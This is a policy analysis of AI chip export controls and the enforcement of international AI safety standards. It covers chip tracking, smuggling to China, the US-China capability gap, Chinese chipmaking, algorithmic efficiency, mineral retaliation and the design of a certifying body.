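Hardware could also report how much work a chip does, or stop the chip at a set limit. One proposed design would put 10,000 security circuits on each chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an H100. The difficulty is making the circuits secure, and nobody has built a working prototype. The H100 already counts its own operations, but its engineers designed the counters for finding faults, and a determined owner could probably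 tamper with them.

In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act. Its original text would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on controlled AI chips before export, and exporters would have to report chips that had been moved or tampered with. The bill doesn't appear to have become law by early December 2026, and it will expire in early January unless Congress passes it first. Nvidia has introduced its own software, Fleet Intelligence, to help detect smuggling, though Huang told senators that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

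### Checking the regulator as well as the chips

Chip records can help auditors find a regulator that isn't examining the models trained in its country, although a chip's location alone doesn't show whether the regulator has examined the model it is training. Suppose a country has 20,000 H100s in one data centre. At 40 percent of their peak speed, they can perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations a month, twice the amount of training compute above which the EU places extra obligations on developers. If the regulator has no record of a large training run for the whole year, auditors can ask what the chips were used for. There may be a harmless explanation, since companies also use such clusters to run finished models.

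To confirm the answer, auditors could use what Scher and Thiergart call *compute accounting*. The data centre records its chips' work, and the auditors verify enough of the record to show that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. They might repeat some of the recorded work, but would need a data centre that both sides trusted with the developer's secrets.

Software can also identify training from a data centre's power use and network traffic. In tests where nobody tried to fool it, such software was 95 percent accurate. Even at that accuracy, it can produce many false alarms. If 20 of 1,000 jobs were large training runs and the software classified 95 percent of both the training runs and the other jobs correctly, it would catch 19 training runs but also flag 49 of the other jobs.

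None of these tools can measure whether a regulator's safety tests are any good. To judge that, auditors would have to interview the regulator's staff, read its files and protect whistleblowers. They could also look at prosecutions. The cases in Singapore and Taiwan show that those governments act against at least some smugglers, but a country with no cases may either have no smuggling or not be looking for it.

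The certifying body would need its own evidence too. American agencies and Nvidia hold much of the information about where chips go, and other members would hesitate to decertify a country based on files they couldn't read. An international panel would struggle to settle the Megaspeed dispute today, because the best-known count of the chips comes from the company that sold them.

How much smuggling a standards regime could tolerate depends on its purpose. If members want to make non-compliance expensive, export controls that some chips evade may be good enough, since smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Preventing a single dangerous training run is much harder. GPT-4 was reportedly trained on 25,000 A100s, equivalent to about 7,900 H100s, and Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute is more than 80 times that. The smuggled chips are spread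 among buyers in many places, but a government determined to build one such cluster could probably collect enough of them.

### Objections to tracking

Hospitals, banks and AI developers have reason to worry about a device that reports on their computers, but a location check can be fairly unintrusive. It needs to reveal only that a chip is within a few hundred kilometres of a certain server, and nothing about the data the chip is processing. Cloud companies could warn a regulator when a customer's chip-hours pass a limit, without opening the customer's files. Compute accounting is much more intrusive, so there is a good case for reserving it for the largest data centres.

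Governments may also fear that a tracking device could spy on them or shut down their data centres. China's internet regulator has already questioned whether American chips contain backdoors, according to GamersNexus' *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025). Designers could publish the designs of the security circuits and leave out any remote off switch. That would reassure some buyers, but not a government that suspects the factory of adding something to the published design. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recommends a modest security standard under which inspectors can detect tampering even if they couldn't prevent it, which works only where they have access to the devices.

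Chipmakers object that customers will prefer untracked chips from a competitor. If the exporting countries imposed the same rule on all their chipmakers, none would lose sales to another, although Huawei could still advertise its chips as free of American tracking. Governments could offset this by approving licences faster and allowing larger orders for buyers who accept tracking. Honest data centre operators might readily accept those terms, especially in Southeast Asia, where new American licence rules now delay their orders because of suspicions about other buyers.

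## What denying chips has done and how the targets have responded

Chip controls can still harm the country they target when some chips get through, and China's experience since 2022 is the only large test of how much. It also helps to show how much the target can make the sellers lose in return. It can't show whether a government would change its AI laws to get chips back, because the United States never offered China that exchange. A month before the first rule, the US national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called for "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, including advanced chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls are primarily about advanced AI and only secondarily about chips.

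### The gap in computing power

In November 2026 the United States had roughly seven times as much AI computing capacity as China, according to Dan Wang in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*. The gap is still growing. The United States received 78 percent of the AI compute added worldwide in the first half of 2026, up from an average of 72 percent since 2022, according to Epoch AI figures reported by the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only 10 percent of the computing power, so its average chip is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. A survey described by Liang (2026) in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* found only three of the 60 largest in China, though Chinese sites are harder to identify from public records.

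Even a small share of the world's AI compute can be a lot, because the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If that growth continues and China keeps a tenth of the total, China will have about eleven times as much compute in two years as it has now.

Chinese developers have complained about the shortage for years. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, never money. Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said at a Beijing conference in January 2026 that OpenAI put enormous computing power into research while his own team used most of its supply to serve customers. He gave Chinese companies at most a 20 percent chance of overtaking the leading American developers within three to five years. Tang Jie,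 the founder of Z.ai, warned at the same event that the gap might be widening. These complaints are consistent with the measured difference in compute, though companies that are behind also have a motive to blame a chip shortage.

### The gap in months

Evaluators measure the American lead in months by finding the earliest American model that performs as well as a new Chinese one and counting the time between their releases. Epoch AI has done this for models released since 2023. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model released two months later. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the UK AI Security Institute has done similar work on hacking skills.

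| Models compared with the American frontier | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models from 2023 to 2025 | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 overall and 4 in hacking | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking only | 4 to 7 | Clark |

The estimated lag depends heavily on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's published results put V4 Pro only about two months behind. In CAISI's tests, it scored 97 percent on a mathematics contest, close to the 100 percent scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but only 44 percent on an unpublished programming test, where GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. Unpublished tests are usually a better guide because developers can prepare a model for public ones, sometimes without meaning to.

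Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, caused a similar dispute. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that it beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) found it well behind in hacking. The evaluators asked each model to exploit 41 known flaws in a web browser. Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run code of its choice on the target, while the best American models did so in 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

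Estimates from late 2026 are no lower. Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months, and *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that it may reach nine. A few months can mean a large difference in ability. On CAISI's combined scale, GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 percent of the time.

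### Why analysts disagree about the cause

Epoch AI's comparison begins in 2023, but the controls began in October 2022, so the comparison can't show whether they increased China's lag. The early controls were also weak, because Nvidia could still legally sell China the modified A800 and H800 chips until October 2023 and the modified H20 until April 2025.

Chinese developers may also lack compute because they have less money. In testimony to Congress, the Brookings researcher Chan attributed the shortage to both the controls and limited capital. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Alibaba would therefore probably have bought far fewer chips than Microsoft even without the controls. But the controls can also reduce spending. Tencent told investors in 2025 that it was spending less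 than planned because it couldn't get enough chips.

Europe is a useful comparison because most of its companies could buy Nvidia's chips without restriction, yet they built much less computing capacity than American companies, and their models were no better than China's. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, Mistral Medium 3, a French model from May 2025, scored 135, while DeepSeek-R1, released four months earlier, scored 139. Access to chips isn't enough to produce a leading model. But China has larger technology companies and more AI engineers than Europe, so it might have made better use of the same access.

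RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) says the controls have substantially slowed China, even though good Chinese models keep appearing. It explains that controls affect a single training run less easily than a whole industry, because a developer with too few chips can give most of them to its next model and leave fewer for experiments and customers. If RAND is right, comparing each country's best models understates how much the controls have slowed China.

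The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* is much more critical of the policy. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* points out that Chinese developers are also pursuing other kinds of progress, partly because of industry constraints and partly because Beijing wants them to. They may therefore look further behind on tests of frontier ability than they are in the work they care about most.

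Anthropic argues that the United States could secure a commanding lead by 2028 if it tightened the controls and stopped Chinese developers from training on the outputs of American models. Anthropic competes with those developers and would benefit from both measures. But smuggled chips, rented chips and copied outputs all helped China keep up, so the measured lag would probably have been longer under a strictly enforced policy.

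The controls probably explain a good part of the difference in computing power, especially since 2025, when several Chinese companies had money for chips they couldn't buy. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many months the controls added to the lag.

### What China can make for itself

Huawei's main AI chip in 2025 was the Ascend 910C, which joins two processors in one package. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of them in 2026. Each is roughly 80 percent as fast as an H100, so together they would equal about 470,000 H100s, or about 70 percent of Epoch AI's median estimate of all the computing power smuggled into China through 2025.

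The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made some of Huawei's earlier chips. SemiAnalysis estimates that TSMC produced almost three million Ascend processors before late 2024 for a company that passed them to Huawei. Huawei could draw on that stock while its Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, expanded production.

SMIC can't buy extreme ultraviolet machines, so it has to use older machines that print its finest patterns in several exposures. Each exposure is another chance to misalign the pattern. Suppose a chip has 20 critical layers and each exposure succeeds 99 percent of the time. With one exposure per layer, 82 percent of the chips (0.99²⁰) would work, but with three, only 55 percent (0.99⁶⁰) would. Real factories also have many other sources of defects. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the share of usable Ascend chips, known as the *yield*, had risen to nearly 40 percent from about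 20 percent a year earlier.

China is trying to build its own extreme ultraviolet machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had a prototype that could produce the light but hadn't yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

Memory may be an even tighter limit. The United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China in December 2024, after Chinese companies had built a large stockpile. SemiAnalysis expected the leading Chinese producer, CXMT, to make about two million stacks of this memory in 2026. Each Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so that would be enough for about 250,000 chips, well under half of Huawei's plan.

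Chinese chips have improved despite these limits. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) found that the chips were closing the gap in processing speed and data transfer, but that major bottlenecks remained. CEPA, a Washington think tank, says that Chinese and American AI models are nearing parity, but that Huawei can make only a fraction of the advanced chips that American factories can.

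### Whether the controls sped up substitution

China was trying to make its own chips before the controls, though opponents often say the controls pushed it to do so. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and adopted ambitious self-sufficiency targets in 2015, and Huawei had an AI chip, the first Ascend 910, in 2019. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* supports the controls, arguing that China already has the motive to catch up and that selling it chips or chipmaking equipment provides the means.

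The early dates show that China wanted its own chip industry before 2022, but they don't show that Chinese companies would have bought its chips. Most preferred Nvidia's chips and software. When they could no longer count on getting Nvidia's chips, Huawei gained customers who helped pay for its next designs and found faults in its current ones.

Restrictions on chipmaking machines, by contrast, limit how many chips Huawei can supply to those new customers. Together, the two controls seem to have made Chinese demand for domestic chips grow much faster than China's capacity to produce them. A group of countries that withheld chips but kept selling the machines would give a rival industry both customers and equipment.

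Chip controls that enforce an AI standard might encourage less substitution than the American controls did. A government that could regain access to chips by passing a law would have less reason to spend billions on inferior ones, provided it trusted that access would be restored.

### Better algorithms

Even perfectly enforced chip controls become less effective as developers learn to do more with the same hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that training becomes about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer would need about 216 (6³) times less compute after three years to get the same result.

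A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could then be trained with about 4.6 × 10²³. The last column below shows how long that would take on 760 H100s if they ran at 40 percent of their peak speed. That is the most H100s a data centre can rent to Chinese companies without triggering the licence rule of November 2026.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute needed after three years | Time on 760 H100s |
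|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | About 10 years |
| Threefold | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | About 5 months |
| Sixfold | 4.6 × 10²³ | About 18 days |

A threshold that blocks a frontier model today could allow an equally capable one in 2029. To keep blocking the same capability, regulators would have to lower the threshold by a factor of six every year.

Chinese developers have already made large gains of this kind. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, a November 2025 model, with one fifth of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023. Kimi still scored 145 on the capabilities index, compared with about 126 for GPT-4. Some of the improvement may have come from copying newer American models or from using more computing power to answer each question.

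American developers also need less training compute than outsiders thought. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that the company had trained most of its 2026 models with under 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Those models are apparently below the compute threshold in California's frontier AI law. About 32,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in three months. By Epoch AI's median estimate, enough chips were smuggled into China through 2025 for about 20 such training runs at once.

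The sixfold figure may exaggerate what a country with few chips can achieve. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the past efficiency gains appear only when developers train at large scale. Frontier companies also keep their best methods secret, so others have to rediscover them, steal them or hire the people who know them.

Compute still matters for finding those methods. Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capabilities, but calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers may need to try many ideas at considerable scale before one works, and the compute used in the final training run doesn't include what they spent on the failures. A company with fewer chips can run fewer experiments at once, which is the disadvantage Lin described. It also has to divide its chips between research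 and serving customers. A more efficient model uses less compute for each answer, but the company still needs more chips if use grows faster than efficiency.

Rough arithmetic helps to explain how China can have so much less compute and still be only months behind. If the world's chips provide 3.3 times as much computing power each year and algorithms become six times as efficient, developers' *effective compute* grows about 20-fold a year. At that rate it takes about eight months to grow sevenfold:

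log(7) / log(20) ≈ 0.65 years

The result is close to the measured lag, but the match may be partly luck. The calculation assumes that both countries' algorithms improve at the same pace and that both use the same share of their chips for frontier models. Under these assumptions, doubling China's compute would shorten its lag by just under three months.

Chip denial therefore seems better at preserving a lead than at keeping a capability out of a country for good. For a safety standard, a delay of a few months could be valuable if governments used it to prepare defences against a dangerous capability, but otherwise it would only postpone the danger.

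### Costs to the sellers

In April 2025, Nvidia announced a $5.5 billion charge for the H20, but the charge came to $4.5 billion because the company could reuse some materials. Its rival AMD expected to lose up to $800 million on a similar chip. In October 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero.

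Nvidia could absorb these losses because other customers wanted more chips than it could make. Its total revenue rose from $130 billion to $216 billion in the year to January 2026. During a shortage, factories can often use capacity meant for Chinese orders to supply other customers. In a slump, factories would sit idle, so denying sales would cost chipmakers much more and give them a stronger reason to lobby for an exception.

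*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), by Crosignani and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, studied earlier American controls on sales to particular Chinese companies. It estimated that the announcements of these controls reduced the stock market value of the affected American suppliers by about $130 billion. Those suppliers also became less profitable and employed fewer people, and the study found no sign that they had replaced their lost Chinese customers.

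In 2025 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally supports the technology industry, estimated that ending all American chip sales to China would cost US companies about $77 billion in sales in the first year and reduce their research spending by 24 percent, or roughly $14 billion. The estimate assumes that companies cut research when they lose revenue. Nvidia has so far raised its research spending instead, from $7.3 billion to $12.9 billion in the two years to January 2025, but its sales outside China were growing quickly. A smaller company that depended on China might have had to cut back.

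### When Beijing turns chips away

Chinese policy caused some of Nvidia's lost business. In September 2025, according to the Financial Times, China's internet regulator told the country's largest technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for them. Reuters reported in November that Beijing had barred foreign AI chips from new data centres with state funding. After the United States agreed to let Nvidia sell the much better H200, Chinese customs officials at first refused to let it in, but the government later approved purchases by a few companies.

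Beijing may have been bargaining, protecting Huawei's sales, or acting on a real fear of hidden controls in the chips. Whatever its motive, it was willing to let its AI companies go without hardware they wanted. A trade club that estimated its leverage from those companies' demand would overestimate what the government would concede for the chips.

### Minerals and magnets

China has also restricted exports of its own. In August 2023 it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, lasers and night-vision equipment. It produced about 98 percent of the world's primary gallium. In December 2024, a day after Washington announced new chip controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

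The ban didn't persuade Washington to relax those controls. The US Geological Survey had estimated that a complete halt in Chinese gallium and germanium exports would reduce American output by about $3.4 billion, a small loss for an economy of nearly $30 trillion. American buyers also got around the ban. Reuters reported that antimony imports from Thailand and Mexico jumped, much as AI chips had reached China through Malaysia and Singapore.

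China's restrictions on rare earths had much more effect. China refines about 90 percent of these metals, which go into the powerful magnets in cars, aircraft and missiles. In April 2025 it required export licences for seven rare earths, mainly in response to President Trump's new tariffs. Within weeks some carmakers were short of magnets, and Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week.

The United States imposed new restrictions on chip design software in May and lifted them in July, after China agreed to speed up its rare-earth licences. That month Washington also said it would let Nvidia sell the H20 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the decision was part of the deal on rare-earth magnets. Nvidia had also been lobbying for this, so rare earths may not have been the only reason.

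In October 2025 China announced that it would also require licences for some goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths accounted for at least 0.1 percent of their value. The rule resembled the American foreign direct product rule, and it came ten days after BIS extended its restrictions to the subsidiaries of listed companies. After Trump met President Xi Jinping at the end of the month, each government agreed to suspend its new measure for a year. Trump still refused to allow sales of the B30A, a more advanced Nvidia chip that China wanted, as the think tank IFP notes.

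China's retaliation changed American chip policy within months, but there is no sign that the chip controls changed China's AI laws. This is a bad sign for a club that tries to enforce a standard against China. Its members would first need other sources of rare earths, and new mines and refineries take years to build. A small country that depends on imported chips usually cannot make a comparable threat.

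China is preparing to control exports of AI itself. On 16 October 2026 it proposed restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but exempts access through websites and apps, and technology that developers have already published. ChinaTalk reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

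If China kept its best models at home, countries that now build on them would need other models, perhaps from a club's members. A club that had already banned Chinese AI would lose little from the new controls. Another interruption in the supply of magnets would be a much greater threat to it.

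## Who would set the standards and who could enforce them against leading states

Most frontier developers are in the United States and China, and both countries can retaliate against a government that judges them harshly. If a certifying body could refuse certificates only to small countries, it would have no power over the most dangerous models.

The United States would probably fail a strict standard today. Trager and colleagues outline a scheme in which national regulators would license frontier models. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) explain in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that President Trump's executive order of June 2026 expressly rules out mandatory licensing and instead invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before a release. China might do better on paper because it has binding rules for public AI services, but foreign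 auditors would struggle to check how its officials apply them.

### What a refusal would cost

According to the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 percent. A country that stopped buying AI from both would have to rely on suppliers with the remaining 10 percent, some of which American companies probably also own.

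The refusing countries would also risk retaliation, which a large state can aim at one of them. Suppose ten members would each be 1 unit better off if the United States lost its certificate, after counting their lost trade. If the United States responded with tariffs that cost 5 units to whichever member proposed the vote, the group would still gain 5 units, but the proposer would lose 4, so no member would want to propose it.

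The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has faced a milder version of the problem of enforcing standards against a leading state. In 2016 it gave the United States the lowest possible grade for knowing who really owns American companies, but the country's other grades were good enough to keep it off the grey list. Congress later required companies to report their owners, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted those formed in the United States.

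Governments have been more willing to refuse a leading state's product. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, China grounded the plane on 11 March 2019 and the EU followed a day later. The American regulator, which had approved the design, grounded it on 13 March. European officials then did their own review and let the plane return about two months after the Americans had. Each government was protecting its own passengers, and none had to declare the American regulator unfit. A government could refuse a dangerous American AI model in the same way, though doing so would put much less pressure on Washington to change its laws.

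### Where governments stood at the end of 2026

The American government wants to sell AI widely and opposes binding international rules for it. The Star's *White House adviser calls for US to defend its AI lead* (2025) reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, called in 2025 for exports of "AI tech stacks" that combine chips, algorithms and applications. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain AI at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, while President Xi Jinping urged the United States and China to coordinate on safety.

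China is building an institution of its own. Tanner and colleagues count 29 countries that signed an agreement in July 2026 to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, a very different role from inspecting regulators and penalising failures. Beijing is also suspicious of American safety rules. In late August or early September, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV accused the United States of using safety limits to control the technology.

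The EU has the strongest binding rules of the three, although it has delayed some of them. At the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July, the EU's representative called for an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. The EU has also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths.

All three accepted a set of principles that G20 ministers adopted in North Carolina on 2 September. The official text, the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), asks governments to apply existing sector rules "where appropriate" and to limit new rules to gaps that existing law can't adequately address. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reports that the principles call on countries to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI, but the official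 text doesn't include this. A government could create an AI regulator to fill a gap in existing law without contradicting the principles.

The principles are less compatible with certifying countries. They call on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies" and describe international cooperation as voluntary. In the accompanying statement (G20, 2026), ministers add that technical standards should avoid creating unnecessary obstacles to trade, and that consumers will decide which AI models best meet their needs. G20 leaders were due to consider the principles at their December summit in Florida. None of this is binding, but a government that penalised another for its AI laws would be acting against a text it had just endorsed.

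### Three possible leaders

| Who leads | Whom they could punish | Means | Who could punish the leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States and its allies | Countries that import chips; China only a little more than now | Chips, cloud services and market access | Nobody could easily punish the United States |
| The United States and China | Almost every other country | Chips, minerals and the two largest AI industries | Each could punish the other |
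| Importers such as the EU | Companies that want to sell to them | Fines and product bans | The United States and China, through tariffs or lost supplies |

The United States and its allies could set standards through Pax Silica, which already includes many of the countries an enforcement regime would need. It had 24 signatories after its June 2026 summit, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands. Taiwan endorsed its principles separately. The Pax Silica declaration is non-binding and concerns supply chains, so members would still have to agree on a safety standard. The State Department is funding a platform to record the origin of chips and minerals and speed up their shipment, starting with a pilot at Panama's ports. Members could later use those records to check where chips go.

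This group could put heavy pressure on a country such as Malaysia or Saudi Arabia, but it has less left to withhold from China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a licence and that Chinese companies had ordered few, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

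The allies could in theory punish the United States, since Taiwan makes most of its advanced chips and the Netherlands makes the machines that print them. But Taiwan depends on American weapons, the Netherlands depends on the NATO alliance, and the chip factories need American equipment and software. So the standards would bind the United States only if its government accepted the allies' judgment voluntarily, or at least feared losing their help against China.

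The United States and China could impose a standard on nearly everyone else, and each has shown that it can hurt the other. Between them, reciprocity might matter more than trade penalties, with each side keeping to the limits because the other would otherwise abandon them. Each would still need a way to verify the other's compliance.

Talks between the United States and China are at a very early stage. In September they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). In November Trump said that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent also said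 they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This is the most specific promise so far, even though Trager and colleagues left military AI out of their proposal because they expected it to be harder to regulate.

Brookings lists the relationship between these talks and chip controls as one of the questions the two governments still need to address. If the two governments agreed on a standard, other countries would have little choice but to accept it, even if the two had chosen rules that suited their own companies.

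The EU has leverage as an importer because companies want its customers, even though it doesn't design the leading AI chips. It can fine or exclude an American developer under the AI Act without asking the American government to change anything. That makes the threat more credible than a threat to ban all American AI, which would cut European businesses off from the tools they use.

Even rules for companies can provoke a government. The Trump administration has used tariffs and other measures to press the EU to loosen digital rules that the largest American technology companies oppose. Importing countries would be harder to intimidate if several large markets adopted the same tests on the same day, because the United States would then have to punish all of them or explain why it had singled one out. The EU could also threaten to withhold lithography machines, but this would hurt a European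 company and give the United States a reason to withhold parts the machines need.

### Fairness to countries without frontier AI

Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group might have to start the scheme, in which case most countries would join a body whose rules others had already written. Those countries may also want something different from it. Before the UN dialogue, governments were the only group of participants to rank building countries' own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The UN's scientific panel attributes the divide between rich and poor countries partly to unequal influence over how AI develops.

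Certification would also cost poor countries more relative to their trade. If a competent regulator costs $3 million a year, that would be 0.03 percent of annual export sales for a country that exports $10 billion of AI products, but 60 percent for one that exports $5 million.

A third objection is that a certifying body would give foreign officials another reason to cut off countries that depend on foreign computing power. When the American government restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, businesses and public bodies in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller states negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models in reserve. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so a club that banned uncertified Chinese AI would take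 away much of that reserve.

Trager and colleagues answer some of these complaints. The international body could monitor companies directly for countries that can't afford a regulator, which would spread the cost among members. It or a separate organisation would share safe AI technology and its benefits. All UN members could comment while the founders designed the scheme. The board would include states with frontier AI, states without it, and technical and civil society experts.

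Board members have influence only if their votes can change a decision. Suppose the board has fifteen seats, divided equally among those three groups, and needs a two-thirds majority to withdraw a certificate. The frontier states could then block the withdrawal of any of their own certificates by winning over one of the other ten members. If a simple majority were enough, eight of those ten could withdraw a frontier state's certificate, but the frontier states might refuse to join under that rule.

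Monitoring as a service is the most persuasive reply because it removes a cost that poor countries face, but it doesn't give them any more computing power. According to Brasil de Fato (2025), Prime Minister Narendra Modi called in 2025 for a global AI compact based on transparency and safety by design, while India also stressed fair access to high-performance computing. India would be hard to persuade to join a scheme that offered safety without that access.

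### Keeping politics out of certificates

Governments can misuse even a technical list. In July 2021 India's foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, told members of his party that their government had kept Pakistan on the FATF's grey list. Pakistan had serious gaps in its controls on terrorist financing, but his remark let Pakistani officials argue that the list was political.

Trager and colleagues want decision procedures that stop states from using the AI body for purposes outside its mandate. Published criteria would help by letting a rejected country see which requirement it had failed and how another country had passed. An appeal to experts from uninvolved countries could correct a biased finding. Auditors would have less reason to please anyone if they served fixed terms and their own governments couldn't recall them.

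These safeguards do not stop founders from choosing criteria that a rival is bound to fail, such as a ban on publishing model weights, and then applying them scrupulously. Independent staff also need funding. When UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, admitted Palestine in 2011, the United States stopped paying its dues, which had covered 22 percent of the agency's budget.

The World Trade Organization offers a partial remedy for fear of retaliation. Its members automatically adopt a panel's ruling unless someone appeals or they all agree to reject it. An AI body could likewise let its auditors' findings take effect unless, say, three quarters of members voted to overturn them. No country would then have to propose punishing the United States, but the United States would foresee this and might stay out.

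### Export controls as bargaining chips

A government that trades chip licences for other favours will struggle to convince anyone that a safety certificate decides who gets chips. The United States allowed some chip sales to China in return for a share of the revenue, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked others to rare-earth magnets. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that, shortly after Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, Reuters reported that the United States had cleared H200 sales to about ten major Chinese companies. The approvals may have been unrelated to the meeting, because American officials had been able to grant them since January.

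Other evidence suggests that the US won't simply trade the controls for concessions. Another analysis from CFR observes that the new US-China Board of Trade seems to leave advanced chips and export controls out of its bargaining. In September Lutnick said he saw no reason to ease the existing controls, and in November the Commerce Department announced tighter rules on rented chips three days before Trump met Xi. But a government can also tighten a rule to have something to trade away later, and outsiders can't easily tell whether that is the motive.

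The United States could make a certification scheme more credible by separating safety decisions from security decisions. Congress could give certified countries a legal presumption of approval, which officials could override only by publishing a security finding. Even then, China would expect officials to issue a security finding against it every time. Countries such as Brazil or Indonesia, which have fewer disputes with the United States, would find American promises more convincing, although the United States added both to its chip licensing rules in November because of smuggling.

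### The case against restricting AI trade

Some critics oppose restrictions on AI more generally. When Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill to ban superintelligence, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation replied that AI's benefits are already tangible while many of the worst risks are speculative. He cited benefits to medical research, productivity and family costs, and argued that China would keep developing advanced AI if the United States stopped.

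Castro was criticising a domestic ban, so his argument applies only partly to trade restrictions. His point about benefits still applies well, because a country that can't buy chips or models loses useful medicine and software along with the dangerous uses. His point about China is stronger against a country that stops alone than against a group that restricts trade with countries that refuse to stop. Sanders and Casar include international agreements and export controls in their plan for this reason. This answers Castro only if those measures could change China's behaviour, and there is little evidence that they could.

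According to the Carnegie Endowment, some opponents of export restrictions want American companies to enter foreign markets early, because customers who build on one country's cloud services and software find it expensive to switch. They warn that customers turned away by the United States will help rivals grow, and point to American controls on commercial satellites, which may have encouraged other countries' space industries. They also fear that governments denied chips will stop cooperating on AI safety.

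Defenders of export controls reply that China can't yet make enough advanced chips for itself, let alone replace American exports. They also worry that selling large clusters to more countries would turn a race between two powers into a race among four or five, leaving less time to test models. A certification scheme could partly answer both sides by allowing free sales to countries that regulate well, but only if buyers trusted the offer.

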